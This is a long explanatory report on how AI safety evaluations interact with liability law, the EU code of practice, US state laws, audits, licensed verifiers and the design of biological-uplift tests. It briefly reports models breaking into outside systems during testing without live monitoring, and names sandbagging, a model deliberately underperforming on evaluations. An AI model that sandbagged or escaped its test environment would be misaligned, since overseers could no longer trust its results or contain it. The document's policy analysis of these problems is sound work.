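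The effect also has limits. About half of the jurors found the conventional doctor negligent, so custom reduced the risk of an adverse verdict by roughly a quarter. That could still be enough to discourage a better practice. Averaging the two medical versions gives negligence rates of 49% for a conventional choice and 65% for an unconventional one. Suppose those rates applied to a developer, and let *h* be the chance of serious harm if it relies on the usual tests. An unfamiliar method would reduce that chance by a share *r*. The chance of harm followed by blame is then:

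- with the usual tests: 0.49 × *h*
- with the unfamiliar method: 0.65 × (1 − *r*) × *h*

The second is smaller only if *r* exceeds 1 − 0.49 / 0.65, or about 0.25. So a method that prevented one disaster in five would leave the company more exposed to blame than the method it replaced.

The calculation uses rates from students judging a doctor, so it only illustrates the incentive. A developer can also avoid the problem by running both the usual tests and the better one. That costs more and, less obviously, if the extra test finds a danger, the company can no longer say that nobody knew about it.

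### Following advice that turns out to be wrong

A developer that releases a model because it passed a test resembles a doctor who follows a computer's recommendation. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) studied how people judge the doctor. In a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults, each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system that the hospital used routinely recommended either the standard dose of a drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

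In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new American participants, German adults and German physicians. The physicians' responses matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, while American courts often leave the decision to a lay jury.

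| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard | Rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

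(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a slip.)

In the 2020 experiment, doctors who followed the AI's advice received an average rating of 5.43, and those who overruled it averaged 4.21, a difference of 1.22 points. Doctors who gave the standard dose averaged 5.16, and those who gave the other dose averaged 4.48, a difference of 0.68. Following the AI therefore protected doctors more than following standard practice did. In both "accepted" rows, the AI's advice was harmful, yet following it still improved the doctor's rating.

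The protection was much smaller three years later. The same calculation for the 2023 American sample gives 0.42 points for following the AI and 0.29 for choosing the standard dose. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the two experiments also worded the rating question differently. German adults gave more weight to the standard dose than to the AI. The only comparison that held in every group was that people judged accepting standard advice more reasonable than rejecting it.

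Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the participants who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks, though they report the same pattern with everyone included. Real jurors would also hear from lawyers and rival experts, which the participants did not. And jurors might be much less forgiving of a developer than of a doctor, who is a sympathetic figure and didn't write the software. A developer chooses its tests, sometimes writes them, and makes money when its model passes.

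### Answering for the procedure

Judging an organisation by the procedure it followed is often sensible, and hard to avoid when disasters are rare. Suppose 100 developers each take a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. On average, 99 of them won't cause one, and anyone who looks only at results will think those 99 were careful.

Psychologists have studied whether people make better decisions when they must justify how they decided or when they must answer for the result. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the early research, and *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) also covers later experiments. In most of these, people decided better when they had to justify their procedure. They searched for information more thoroughly, estimated probabilities better, and were less inclined to keep spending on a failing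 project. People who had to answer only for results may have felt more stress, with no guidance on how to do better.

In most of these experiments, however, participants didn't know which procedures the evaluator would favour, so they had to think hard about the problem to prepare for any reasonable objection. Employees usually do know what their superiors will accept. Patil and colleagues argue that holding people accountable for their process could then make decisions worse, because the easiest procedure to defend is the one everybody already approves of, even if it is flawed. They present this as a possible consequence in organisations, not as an experimental finding.

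The difference matters for how an authority questions a developer about its procedures. The question "Did you run the standard suite?" has a known right answer, which the company can prepare months in advance. If the company instead expects to be asked "Why would your tests have caught a model that could help a novice make a virus?", it has to examine its tests, because that question has no known right answer.

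The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders regard them as proper, and keep these structures loosely connected to the daily work. A developer might present benchmark scores to its safety committee every month while the people who decide on releases rely on something else. Similarly, Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often can't examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it, and the public is reassured because an audit happened. Such an auditor could confirm that a developer has a testing policy and follows it without learning whether the tests find anything.

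Companies don't always follow the usual practice. Anthropic stopped running its saturated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1 and relied on the experience of its staff. A company that cared only about appearances would have kept the tests, since they are cheap to run and a long list of them looks thorough. Anthropic drew criticism for the decision, roughly as Keynes would have predicted.

### When a whole trade is careless

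In March 1928, two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Radio broadcasts had warned of the weather, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug owners supplied them. The owners could say that they had equipped their boats as most owners did.

Judge Learned Hand rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device and that courts have the last word on what care requires. In American negligence cases, custom is evidence of reasonable care, and a defendant who followed it is generally better off than one who didn't, but following it doesn't rule out negligence.

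Medicine has traditionally been an exception. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes negligence in malpractice law as a departure from the customary standard of care. Tobia and colleagues note that some American jurisdictions have moved towards asking what a reasonable physician would do. Their experiment suggests that this change may matter less than lawyers expect, since participants gave a similar pattern of answers whether they were asked about a reasonable physician or about most physicians.

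Hand later put the idea of reasonable care into a formula, in a 1947 case about another barge. A defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a laboratory trial costs $2 million, and acting on its result would lower the chance of a $10 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. Then *P* × *L* is $10 million, and a developer that skipped the trial was negligent, however many of its competitors skipped it too. The difficulty is *P*. Nobody can estimate the chance of a biological attack to within a tenth of a percentage point, so the two sides in a lawsuit could each produce a respectable figure that favoured them.

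Legal scholars have begun to apply these rules to AI developers. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) conclude that developers already face a considerable risk of liability under American law, and that a company may add to that risk if it omits the industry's leading safety practices. Matching the leading practices is more demanding than following the usual ones. For example, if one developer runs trials with novices and the others run only benchmarks, the others have followed the usual practice but fallen short of the leading one.

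Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is more doubtful about negligence. The injured person has to identify a precaution that the developer unreasonably failed to take. This is much harder than it was with a radio if nobody knows how to make a powerful model safe, because the developer may have taken every precaution that exists and still have built something too dangerous to release. Weil therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms even if it was careful. Having run standard tests would then be no defence, though a company might still want good tests to help it avoid the harm.

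The closest parallel in 2026 to the tugboats' missing radios is probably the lack of live monitoring. OpenAI wasn't running its monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and other companies whose models broke into outside systems apparently lacked live monitoring too. The omission may therefore have been common, but under Hand's ruling a court could still call it careless, depending on what monitoring would have cost and what it would have caught.

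### Two tests that many people relied on

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks bundled home loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. Investors used the ratings to decide what to buy, and regulators used them to set how much capital a bank had to hold. Many of the securities got AAA, the safest grade. The official inquiry into the crisis reported in 2011 that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

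In the opinion piece *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl blames banks' ability to shop around for ratings. If an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve AAA, the bank took it to a more compliant agency. An agency that refused would have lost business immediately, whereas any penalty for an undeserved rating was years away and unlikely to threaten the firm. Standard & Poor's agreed to pay American authorities $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's agreed to pay nearly $864 million in 2017, after investors and borrowers had already lost far more.

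The most relevant rule change was in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their regulations and find other measures of risk. Banks still pay the rating agencies that rate their securities. Scholl mentions a proposal to assign raters at random, which would stop banks from shopping for favorable ratings but would also remove rating agencies' incentive to compete on quality.

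In June 2017, a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. During a refurbishment, contractors had covered the walls with aluminium panels that had a polyethylene core. Designers and building inspectors relied on product certificates and on Class 0, a British rating based on small-scale tests of how a material's surface burns. A panel could earn a Class 0 rating and still burn fiercely once a large fire reached its core.

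Some people knew that Class 0 was a poor proxy. According to the final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024), a large test in 2001 showed a panel of this type burning violently, but the government neither published the result nor tightened its guidance. The inquiry also found that Arconic, which made the panels, had concealed bad test results, and that Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had added fire-resistant boards to a test rig and left them out of its description of the test.

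The inquiry criticised the government, the manufacturers, the certifiers, the architects and the builders, among others. It had no power to rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. Its lead counsel, Richard Millett, had earlier called the organisations' opening statements a "merry-go-round of buck-passing". In 2018, the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new residential buildings in England above 18 metres, and it later withdrew Class 0 from its guidance.

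| | Credit ratings | Grenfell Tower |
|---|---|---|
| What people relied on | AAA grades | Class 0 and product certificates |
| Who relied on it | Investors, banks and regulators | Designers, builders and inspectors |
| Who paid for the test or rating | The seller of the security | Largely the product's manufacturer |
| Who answered for the failure | Agencies, through settlements years later | Many organisations, in the findings of an inquiry |
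| What rule changed | US regulators had to stop relying on ratings | England banned combustible materials in tall residential walls |

In both cases, the claim that nobody could have known became much less believable once investigators read internal documents. Outsiders can attribute a failure to the field's ignorance even when an insider has an unpublished bad result. A similar defence from an AI developer would be hard to assess without access to its unpublished tests.

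The comparison with AI is imperfect. A bank could ask another agency for a better grade on the same bundle, but a developer can't get a better MMLU score by asking someone else to mark the test honestly. It can choose a different benchmark or an easier format, as OpenAI did with the virology test in 2025. The two disasters are also famous because the tests failed. Many industries rely on shared tests that work fairly well and attract less attention, so these two cases can't show how often relying on a standard test goes wrong.

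### What AI companies have done so far

Common tests have become at least a partial standard at AI companies. All five large developers that Prandi and colleagues studied reported MMLU results, and some safety frameworks define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have already released. But developers don't base their safety claims on MMLU, and the specialised tests they use for weapons and cyberattack still vary.

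There is less evidence that people excuse a company because its competitors would have failed too, and it comes from the experiments on doctors and a financial adviser. The break-ins of 2026 don't test this idea, because the harm happened during evaluation and no developer argued that a good score excused it. OpenAI said its incident should never have occurred. California still sued OpenAI, even though three other developers had by then admitted similar intrusions.

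The companies' own documents give mixed evidence on whether their duty has shrunk to running the tests. In 2025, none of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues examined stated what findings would have proved its conclusion wrong. A reader of such a report can check that the company ran a test, but not what the test was for. Yet several developers added safeguards that year without proof of danger, which they would have had no reason to do if they thought their duty ended with the tests.

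Spreading responsibility is the step with the clearest example. Meta and Google both attributed their models' intrusions to a testing partner's configuration. Anthropic used the same partner but treated the fixes as its own responsibility, so Meta and Google could have responded differently. The example fits the pattern only partly, because the companies were arguing over who had left an internet connection open. No developer appears to have blamed a benchmark's creators, or a regulator that accepted its scores, for a danger the benchmark missed.

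The full sequence is still a prediction based on other fields. Only a serious attack using a released model that had passed the usual tests would show whether a developer makes the argument and whether anyone accepts it.

### Who has to prove what

Some critics think evaluations do harm before any accident happens. Torchbearer Community, a group that trains people to talk to politicians about AI safety, presents an argument from Gabriel Alfour, one of its co-founders, that outside evaluations give the impression that someone is keeping the companies in check. In practice, outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous, and the company may carry on until they do, whereas drug makers and aircraft manufacturers have to demonstrate safety before they sell anything. On this view, even a trustworthy warning achieves little if nobody has to act on it.

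The complaint is right that people can misread a test. The UK AI Security Institute has said its evaluations are not meant to designate any system as safe, but a company can still name the institute in an announcement, and readers may take the absence of a warning as approval. The complaint is also right that a model can be dangerous even if nobody outside the company has had enough time or access to prove it.

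But testing doesn't determine who bears the burden of proof. Drug trials help establish safety because American law forbids companies to sell a new drug until regulators have approved the evidence. Without that law, the same trials would be voluntary. Abolishing evaluations of AI models would leave developers just as free to release them, and the public would have less evidence to support its objections. Torchbearer Community itself concedes that much of what the public knows about AI's dangers came from evaluators who got access and published what they found.

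Shared tests can also make it harder for developers to make excuses. If developers usually report the Virology Capabilities Test, people will notice when one leaves it out. Once a test has shown that models of a certain kind outscore virologists, a company that releases another such model can't plausibly say it had no reason to look for the danger. As with the tugboats' radio, a court could fault a developer for not running a good, cheap test even if few others ran it.

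This reply holds only if the test can detect the danger. A company that skips MMLU hides nothing about weapons, so a missing MMLU score doesn't reveal an important shortfall. If regulators asked companies to run a list of poor tests, it would be easy to see which companies hadn't run them, but the rest could cite their compliance as a defence.

The burden of proof can matter more than the test result. Take a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, and suppose that every safe model passes. One possible rule lets the developer release the model unless it is more likely than not to be dangerous. Another allows release only if the developer can show that the chance is below 1%. (The 1% is only an example, and for a biological weapon many people would want it far lower.)

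| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance of danger after a pass | If others must prove danger | If the developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | Release | Hold back |
| 50% | 5.3% | Release | Hold back |
| 90% | 1.1% | Release | Hold back |
| 99% | 0.1% | Release | Release |

Under the first rule, the developer may release the model without testing it, and a sensitive test can only hurt the company because it might reveal a reason not to release. A weak test is the better choice, since it seldom finds danger and lets the developer cite a pass. Under the second rule, the developer needs a test that catches nearly all dangerous models, because passing a weaker test isn't enough.

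The second rule also has drawbacks. Nine in ten of the models in this example are safe, but they all have to wait until someone develops a test that good. A company that needs to get below 1% also has a strong reason to overstate how many dangerous models its test would catch. Since nobody knows the true figure, whoever enforces the rule would need an independent way to check the company's claim.

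## What laws and voluntary agreements ask of evaluations

Lawmakers have begun to decide how much a developer must prove, and to whom. A rule can require a developer to run a test, to reach a certain result, or to justify its judgement that a model is safe enough to release. A developer can meet either of the first two requirements with a bad test, since a bad test can still produce the required result. Requiring a justification makes a bad test harder to hide, but only if the people who read the justification understand it and have the power to object.

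### The European code

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Their developers' duties include notifying the European Commission, assessing and mitigating risks, and reporting incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice describes these duties in more detail, and one of its chapters covers safety.

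The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They wrote the chapter for 5 to 15 companies. But the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has systemic risk, and the experts warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years.

A company that signs the code promises to run evaluations that suit the risk and are at least state of the art. The code's examples include benchmarks, uplift studies and simulations, but it doesn't name a particular benchmark or set a pass mark. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour. Only two of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed were set up to do that, so a company that ran only off-the-shelf tests would probably not meet this requirement.

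The code's rules on elicitation require testers to be able to get as much out of the model as the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios could. If a plausible attacker could afford 100 million tokens for one attempt, a company that stopped each test attempt at 10 million would arguably break its promise. Testers must also give the model tools like those it will have in real use, and reduce the risk of sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs worse than it can. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and it requires enough engineering support to find the software faults and refusals that lower scores.

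The company must also define levels of risk in measurable terms, including at least one level that its model hasn't reached. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a margin for error. The company chooses the levels itself, so whether this rule holds it to a meaningful result depends largely on whether it has to defend its choice.

A signatory does have to defend them to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must send the office a report that justifies its decision in detail and states the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The three 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues examined left out such conditions. A signatory's report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company has to update the report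 if new developments seriously undermine the company's tests. The public may see only a summary.

### Where benchmarks carry legal weight

Signatories must also have qualified outside assessors test the model. A signatory that searches early and finds none may go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

A company can also skip outside assessment if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that it already considers safe. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk. The company must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

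This is the only place in the code where a company can skip harder tests on the basis of benchmark scores. If both models score near the top of a saturated benchmark, equal scores don't show which is more dangerous. The code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin, which should rule out that comparison, but the company is the first to judge whether it has met those requirements. A model released before the code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

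The exemption probably covers fewer flagship models than it appears to, because a new flagship usually outscores every earlier model. But the code lets companies disregard minor capability gains that don't materially raise the risk. A developer could try to use this allowance for a model like Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic judged to differ only modestly from its predecessor.

### What signing the code is worth

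The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the EU AI Act. According to PYMNTS, the Commission's guidelines add that signing the code brings no presumption of conformity with the Act.

The benefits of signing the code are less concrete. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The law firm Skadden (2025) notes that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information and access, and that adherence is relevant when the Commission sets a fine. Meta declined to sign. It still has to comply with the Act, but it can show its compliance in other ways.

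Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). PPC Land puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. By comparison, California's suit against OpenAI seeks $2,500 per violation.

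Following the usual practice is also a weaker excuse under the code than in an ordinary negligence case, because signatories promise to meet the state of the art, not just to do what most developers do. The two standards could converge, though. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations elsewhere.

All this relies on the AI Office being able to tell a good evaluation from a poor one. Officials who can't spot weak elicitation will have trouble challenging a company's account of it, even if the possible fine is large. The experts who led the drafting thought the office had excellent staff but too few of them, and they wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also complained that nobody there had the job of watching the frontier of AI development.

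### State laws in America

American states have passed several laws that bear on evaluations:

| Law | What it requires | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers publish and follow a framework, and hire an independent auditor every year | Audits from 2028 |
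| California SB 813 | The state designates expert verifiers, whom developers may hire | Procedures due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state AI law register and follow rules on independence | From January 2029 |

None of these laws prescribes a benchmark or a passing score. SB 53 mainly holds developers to their own promises, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company with a vague framework has made few promises that it could break, and Stelling and colleagues found a lot of vagueness in the frameworks they scored. SB 53 also refers to "industry-consensus best practices", but it requires only that the framework describe how the company incorporates them.

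An earlier version of SB 53 would have required a yearly outside audit, with the results going to the attorney general, but legislators removed this requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 1 July, reports that several other bills lost their audit requirements in the same way. Industry groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no settled procedures and no body to discipline bad auditors.

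Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls. State officials can read the whole report, and the public gets a summary.

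This is better than taking the company's word. But a compliance audit checks whether the developer followed its framework, and a developer can follow a framework that relies on a poor test. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Until one does, auditors will have to decide for themselves how thorough to be.

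California's AB 1405 bars auditors on the state's registry from taking on a client if a financial or personal interest would impair their independence. The state can remove offenders from the registry and refer them to the attorney general. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that one rule was weakened. An early version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The law as signed bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for a developer later still has a reason to please the client.

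### Voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that hired an undemanding auditor would risk only embarrassment.

Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

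That organisation can fine brokers or expel them from the trade because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it. An AI standards body without a similar law behind it could expel a developer, but the developer could carry on releasing models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wants companies to be required to fix the problems testers find, and responsibilities to be clearly divided, so that testing doesn't become "a checkbox exercise".

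Some federal proposals would supply more of that force. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would make large developers hire a licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would assess whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate, a question the Illinois audit largely leaves out. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a release if a model doesn't meet high safety standards. His proposal is the clearest example of a duty to reach a result, and it would need tests good enough to justify blocking or reversing a release.

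### Licensed verifiers

The draft federal bill borrows from a broader proposal for private verification bodies. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a version of it in 2023, and a nonprofit called Fathom has campaigned for another. Scholl sets out the basic design:

1. The government decides what outcomes AI developers must achieve, such as keeping a risk below some level.
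2. It licenses private bodies to check whether developers achieve them.
3. Developers choose whether to take part. Those that do, and that earn a certificate, get some protection from lawsuits.

A verifier that does its job badly can lose its licence. In Hadfield and Clark's version, verifiers could also impose meaningful penalties on developers.

The supporters rightly point out that private bodies can pay specialists more than most governments do, and the AI Office's staffing troubles suggest that this matters. Private bodies can also change their tests as soon as models improve, while a legislature might take years to amend a statute. Protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to volunteer and might win over some that would fight a compulsory scheme. The state would still choose the goals. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, has argued that the arrangement would separate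 the facts about safety from the politics of what to do about them.

Under an early draft of California's SB 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves, private organisations would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. In the hypothetical attack on a hospital, the developer could have begun its defence by producing the certificate.

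The law the governor signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such presumption. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides for the state to designate qualified verifiers but doesn't create a certificate for models. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and failing to meet one of the standards doesn't by itself create liability.

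So the law treats an audit as evidence, which could hurt the developer, and doesn't grant immunity. The clause refers to an audit having taken place but doesn't mention its result. A developer could cite the audit as a sign of care, and the hospital's lawyers could reply that the auditor had warned about the weakness the attacker used.

### Scholl's objection

Scholl thinks the market would ruin the scheme because developers would choose whichever verifier was quickest, cheapest and least demanding, as banks did with credit ratings. Buyers of buildings usually want strict fire codes because they would suffer in a fire, but some buyers of AI products might prefer a lenient verifier, since a catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

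He doubts that the threat of punishment would help. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000. Governments have also avoided destroying large accounting firms, because so few are left.

The threat of losing a licence is weaker still when disasters are rare. Suppose a strict verifier's clients each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a lenient verifier's clients have a 0.2% chance. If each verifier has ten clients, the chances of five years without a catastrophe are:

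- strict verifier: 0.999^50 ≈ 95%
- lenient verifier: 0.998^50 ≈ 90%

Both verifiers would probably have a clean record, even though one allowed twice the risk. So a regulator would have to examine how the verifiers work, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to let the government do without.

This objection doesn't defeat the proposal, because a verifier that did only the government's minimum would still do some good if that minimum were high and easy to check. The objection is strongest where verifiers have a lot of discretion, as they would for frontier risks, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe enough.

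### Who picks, when protection ends, and who pays

Whether Scholl or the supporters turn out to be right depends partly on who chooses the verifier. Suppose there are three, each would wrongly pass a dangerous model 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the government assigns one of them, a dangerous model has a 20% chance of getting through. A developer that can try all three, and say nothing about refusals, has a much better chance:

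1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.49

If 10% of models are dangerous and every safe model passes, a model certified by an assigned verifier would have a 2.2% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5.1% if the developer had shopped around for the certificate.

Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping for a favorable one but, as with credit ratings, it would also end competition among verifiers. A milder remedy would be to make developers disclose every verifier they approached and what each one concluded. Verifiers could still compete, but a developer with a string of refusals would look bad in court.

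SB 813 lets verifiers charge the developers they assess, at market rates, but forbids any payment that depends on the result. This prevents the most obvious financial pressure, but a developer unhappy with its result can still hire a different verifier next time. Anthropic has suggested government money or a pooled fund, which would address that problem more directly.

Another choice is whether the protection lapses when the evidence changes. Under the early draft of SB 813, the presumption applied only if the model still had its certificate when the injury happened. That condition would have helped little if nobody reviewed the certificate after issuing it. The evidence can change after release, as when Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filters or when a better harness makes an old model more capable. Under the European code, a company that deliberately changes a model in a way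 that undermines its safety case has to redo the assessment before the change goes on the market. A certificate could be suspended on the same terms.

The last choice is whether verifiers should be liable for their mistakes. SB 813 does not require them to compensate anyone. The state can suspend or terminate a verifier's designation for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor work, but this does not compensate people who have already been hurt. Liability would give verifiers a strong reason to refuse certification when in doubt. It might also drive out small nonprofits, which could never cover the cost of a catastrophe, and leave the work to a few large firms that governments would hesitate to close. Capping liability or requiring insurance might avoid this, though insurers would have to price a risk that nobody can estimate well.

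These choices matter more as the protection gets stronger. Under the signed version of SB 813, a judge or jury can give an audit little weight, so a lenient audit can't do much damage in court and a developer gains little by volunteering for a strict one.

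## What a purpose-built evaluation requires

A law can require a state-of-the-art evaluation, but someone still has to design one. Suppose a model might help novices with the kind of laboratory work that a biological attack requires, and its developer must decide whether to release it with its ordinary safeguards or add stricter biology filters. An MMLU score or a virology exam won't settle this, because neither test involves novices.

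*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), by Gekker, Segal and colleagues at the testing company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), recommends starting with the decision and working backwards. The designer identifies who will use the result and for what, then who might cause harm and how, then which capabilities that person lacks, and finally what level of capability would be dangerous. The designer writes the tasks only after these steps. With a standard suite, the tasks come first and people decide afterwards what the scores mean. The usual sign of trouble is that people have a result before they have agreed what to do about it.

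### Who would do the harm

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written by an intern at the Washington research institute, compares a harm to a gate that a would-be attacker climbs a ladder to reach. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is for that attacker to achieve, not how bad it would be. The attacker already has some of the rungs, such as money, training, equipment or accomplices, and a model may add others. The rungs still missing represent how far the attacker is from being able to cause the harm.

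The same model can therefore be dangerous in one person's hands and nearly useless in another's, even though its benchmark score is the same for both. CSIS describes researchers who used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, made nearly 300, and got 16 that worked. They needed expert staff, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. A tool like this helps a well-equipped laboratory do more, but it does little for a novice at home.

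*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, defined the actor by a minimum and a maximum level of training. For the biological scenarios, participants needed at least one college-level course in a subject like microbiology, but couldn't have finished a degree in the field. The goal in each scenario was to cause 100 or more casualties. The limits on training make it clear that the results don't cover trained biologists or people who have never studied science.

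Evaluators can't recruit terrorists, so they have to guess which characteristics their participants should share with them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to three model reports, warns that AI company employees may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers. If participants are too skilled, the comparison group may do so well without the model that there is little room for the model to help.

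### Where help would matter most

The next step is to break the path to harm into stages. For biological weapons, Gupta and colleagues assigned participants an agent and a target, and asked them to plan how to get materials, produce the agent, prepare the weapon, deploy it, and avoid injury and detection.

A suite usually averages its results, but an attacker has to succeed at every stage. Suppose an attack has five independent stages, with chances of success of 90%, 80%, 10%, 70% and 50%. The average is 60%, but the chance of completing all five is:

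0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

If a model raises the chance at the first stage from 90% to 100%, the overall chance rises only to 2.8%. If it raises the chance at the third stage from 10% to 30%, the overall chance triples to about 7.6%. Testing is therefore most worthwhile at the third stage.

Gekker and colleagues look for capabilities that remove a bottleneck, help with the hardest part of the work, or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. Their example is a software developer who works at a power station or similar site and might attack it from inside. This person can already program and knows the site, so tests of programming or of researching a target from outside add little. A better test is whether a model can help this person move between computers inside the network.

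Designers can choose the wrong bottleneck to test. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model that fails to invent new biological threats may still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. One sign of this mistake is that people using the model get further along the path to harm than its results on the bottleneck test predicted.

### Tasks that can stand in for the danger

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, list five properties of a good laboratory task, in order of importance:

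- It is safe, so that no likely mistake produces anything hazardous.
- It is resolving, meaning that few or no people can finish it without the model.
- It is representative of what the chosen attacker would do, with the equipment that attacker would have.
- It has segments, so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next.
- It has objective measurements, such as the amount of a substance produced.

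In a pilot test of one task, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no experience of laboratory biology had to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a harmless precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, and four of the ten people succeeded, the o1 group would still lead by at least this much about 26% of the time.

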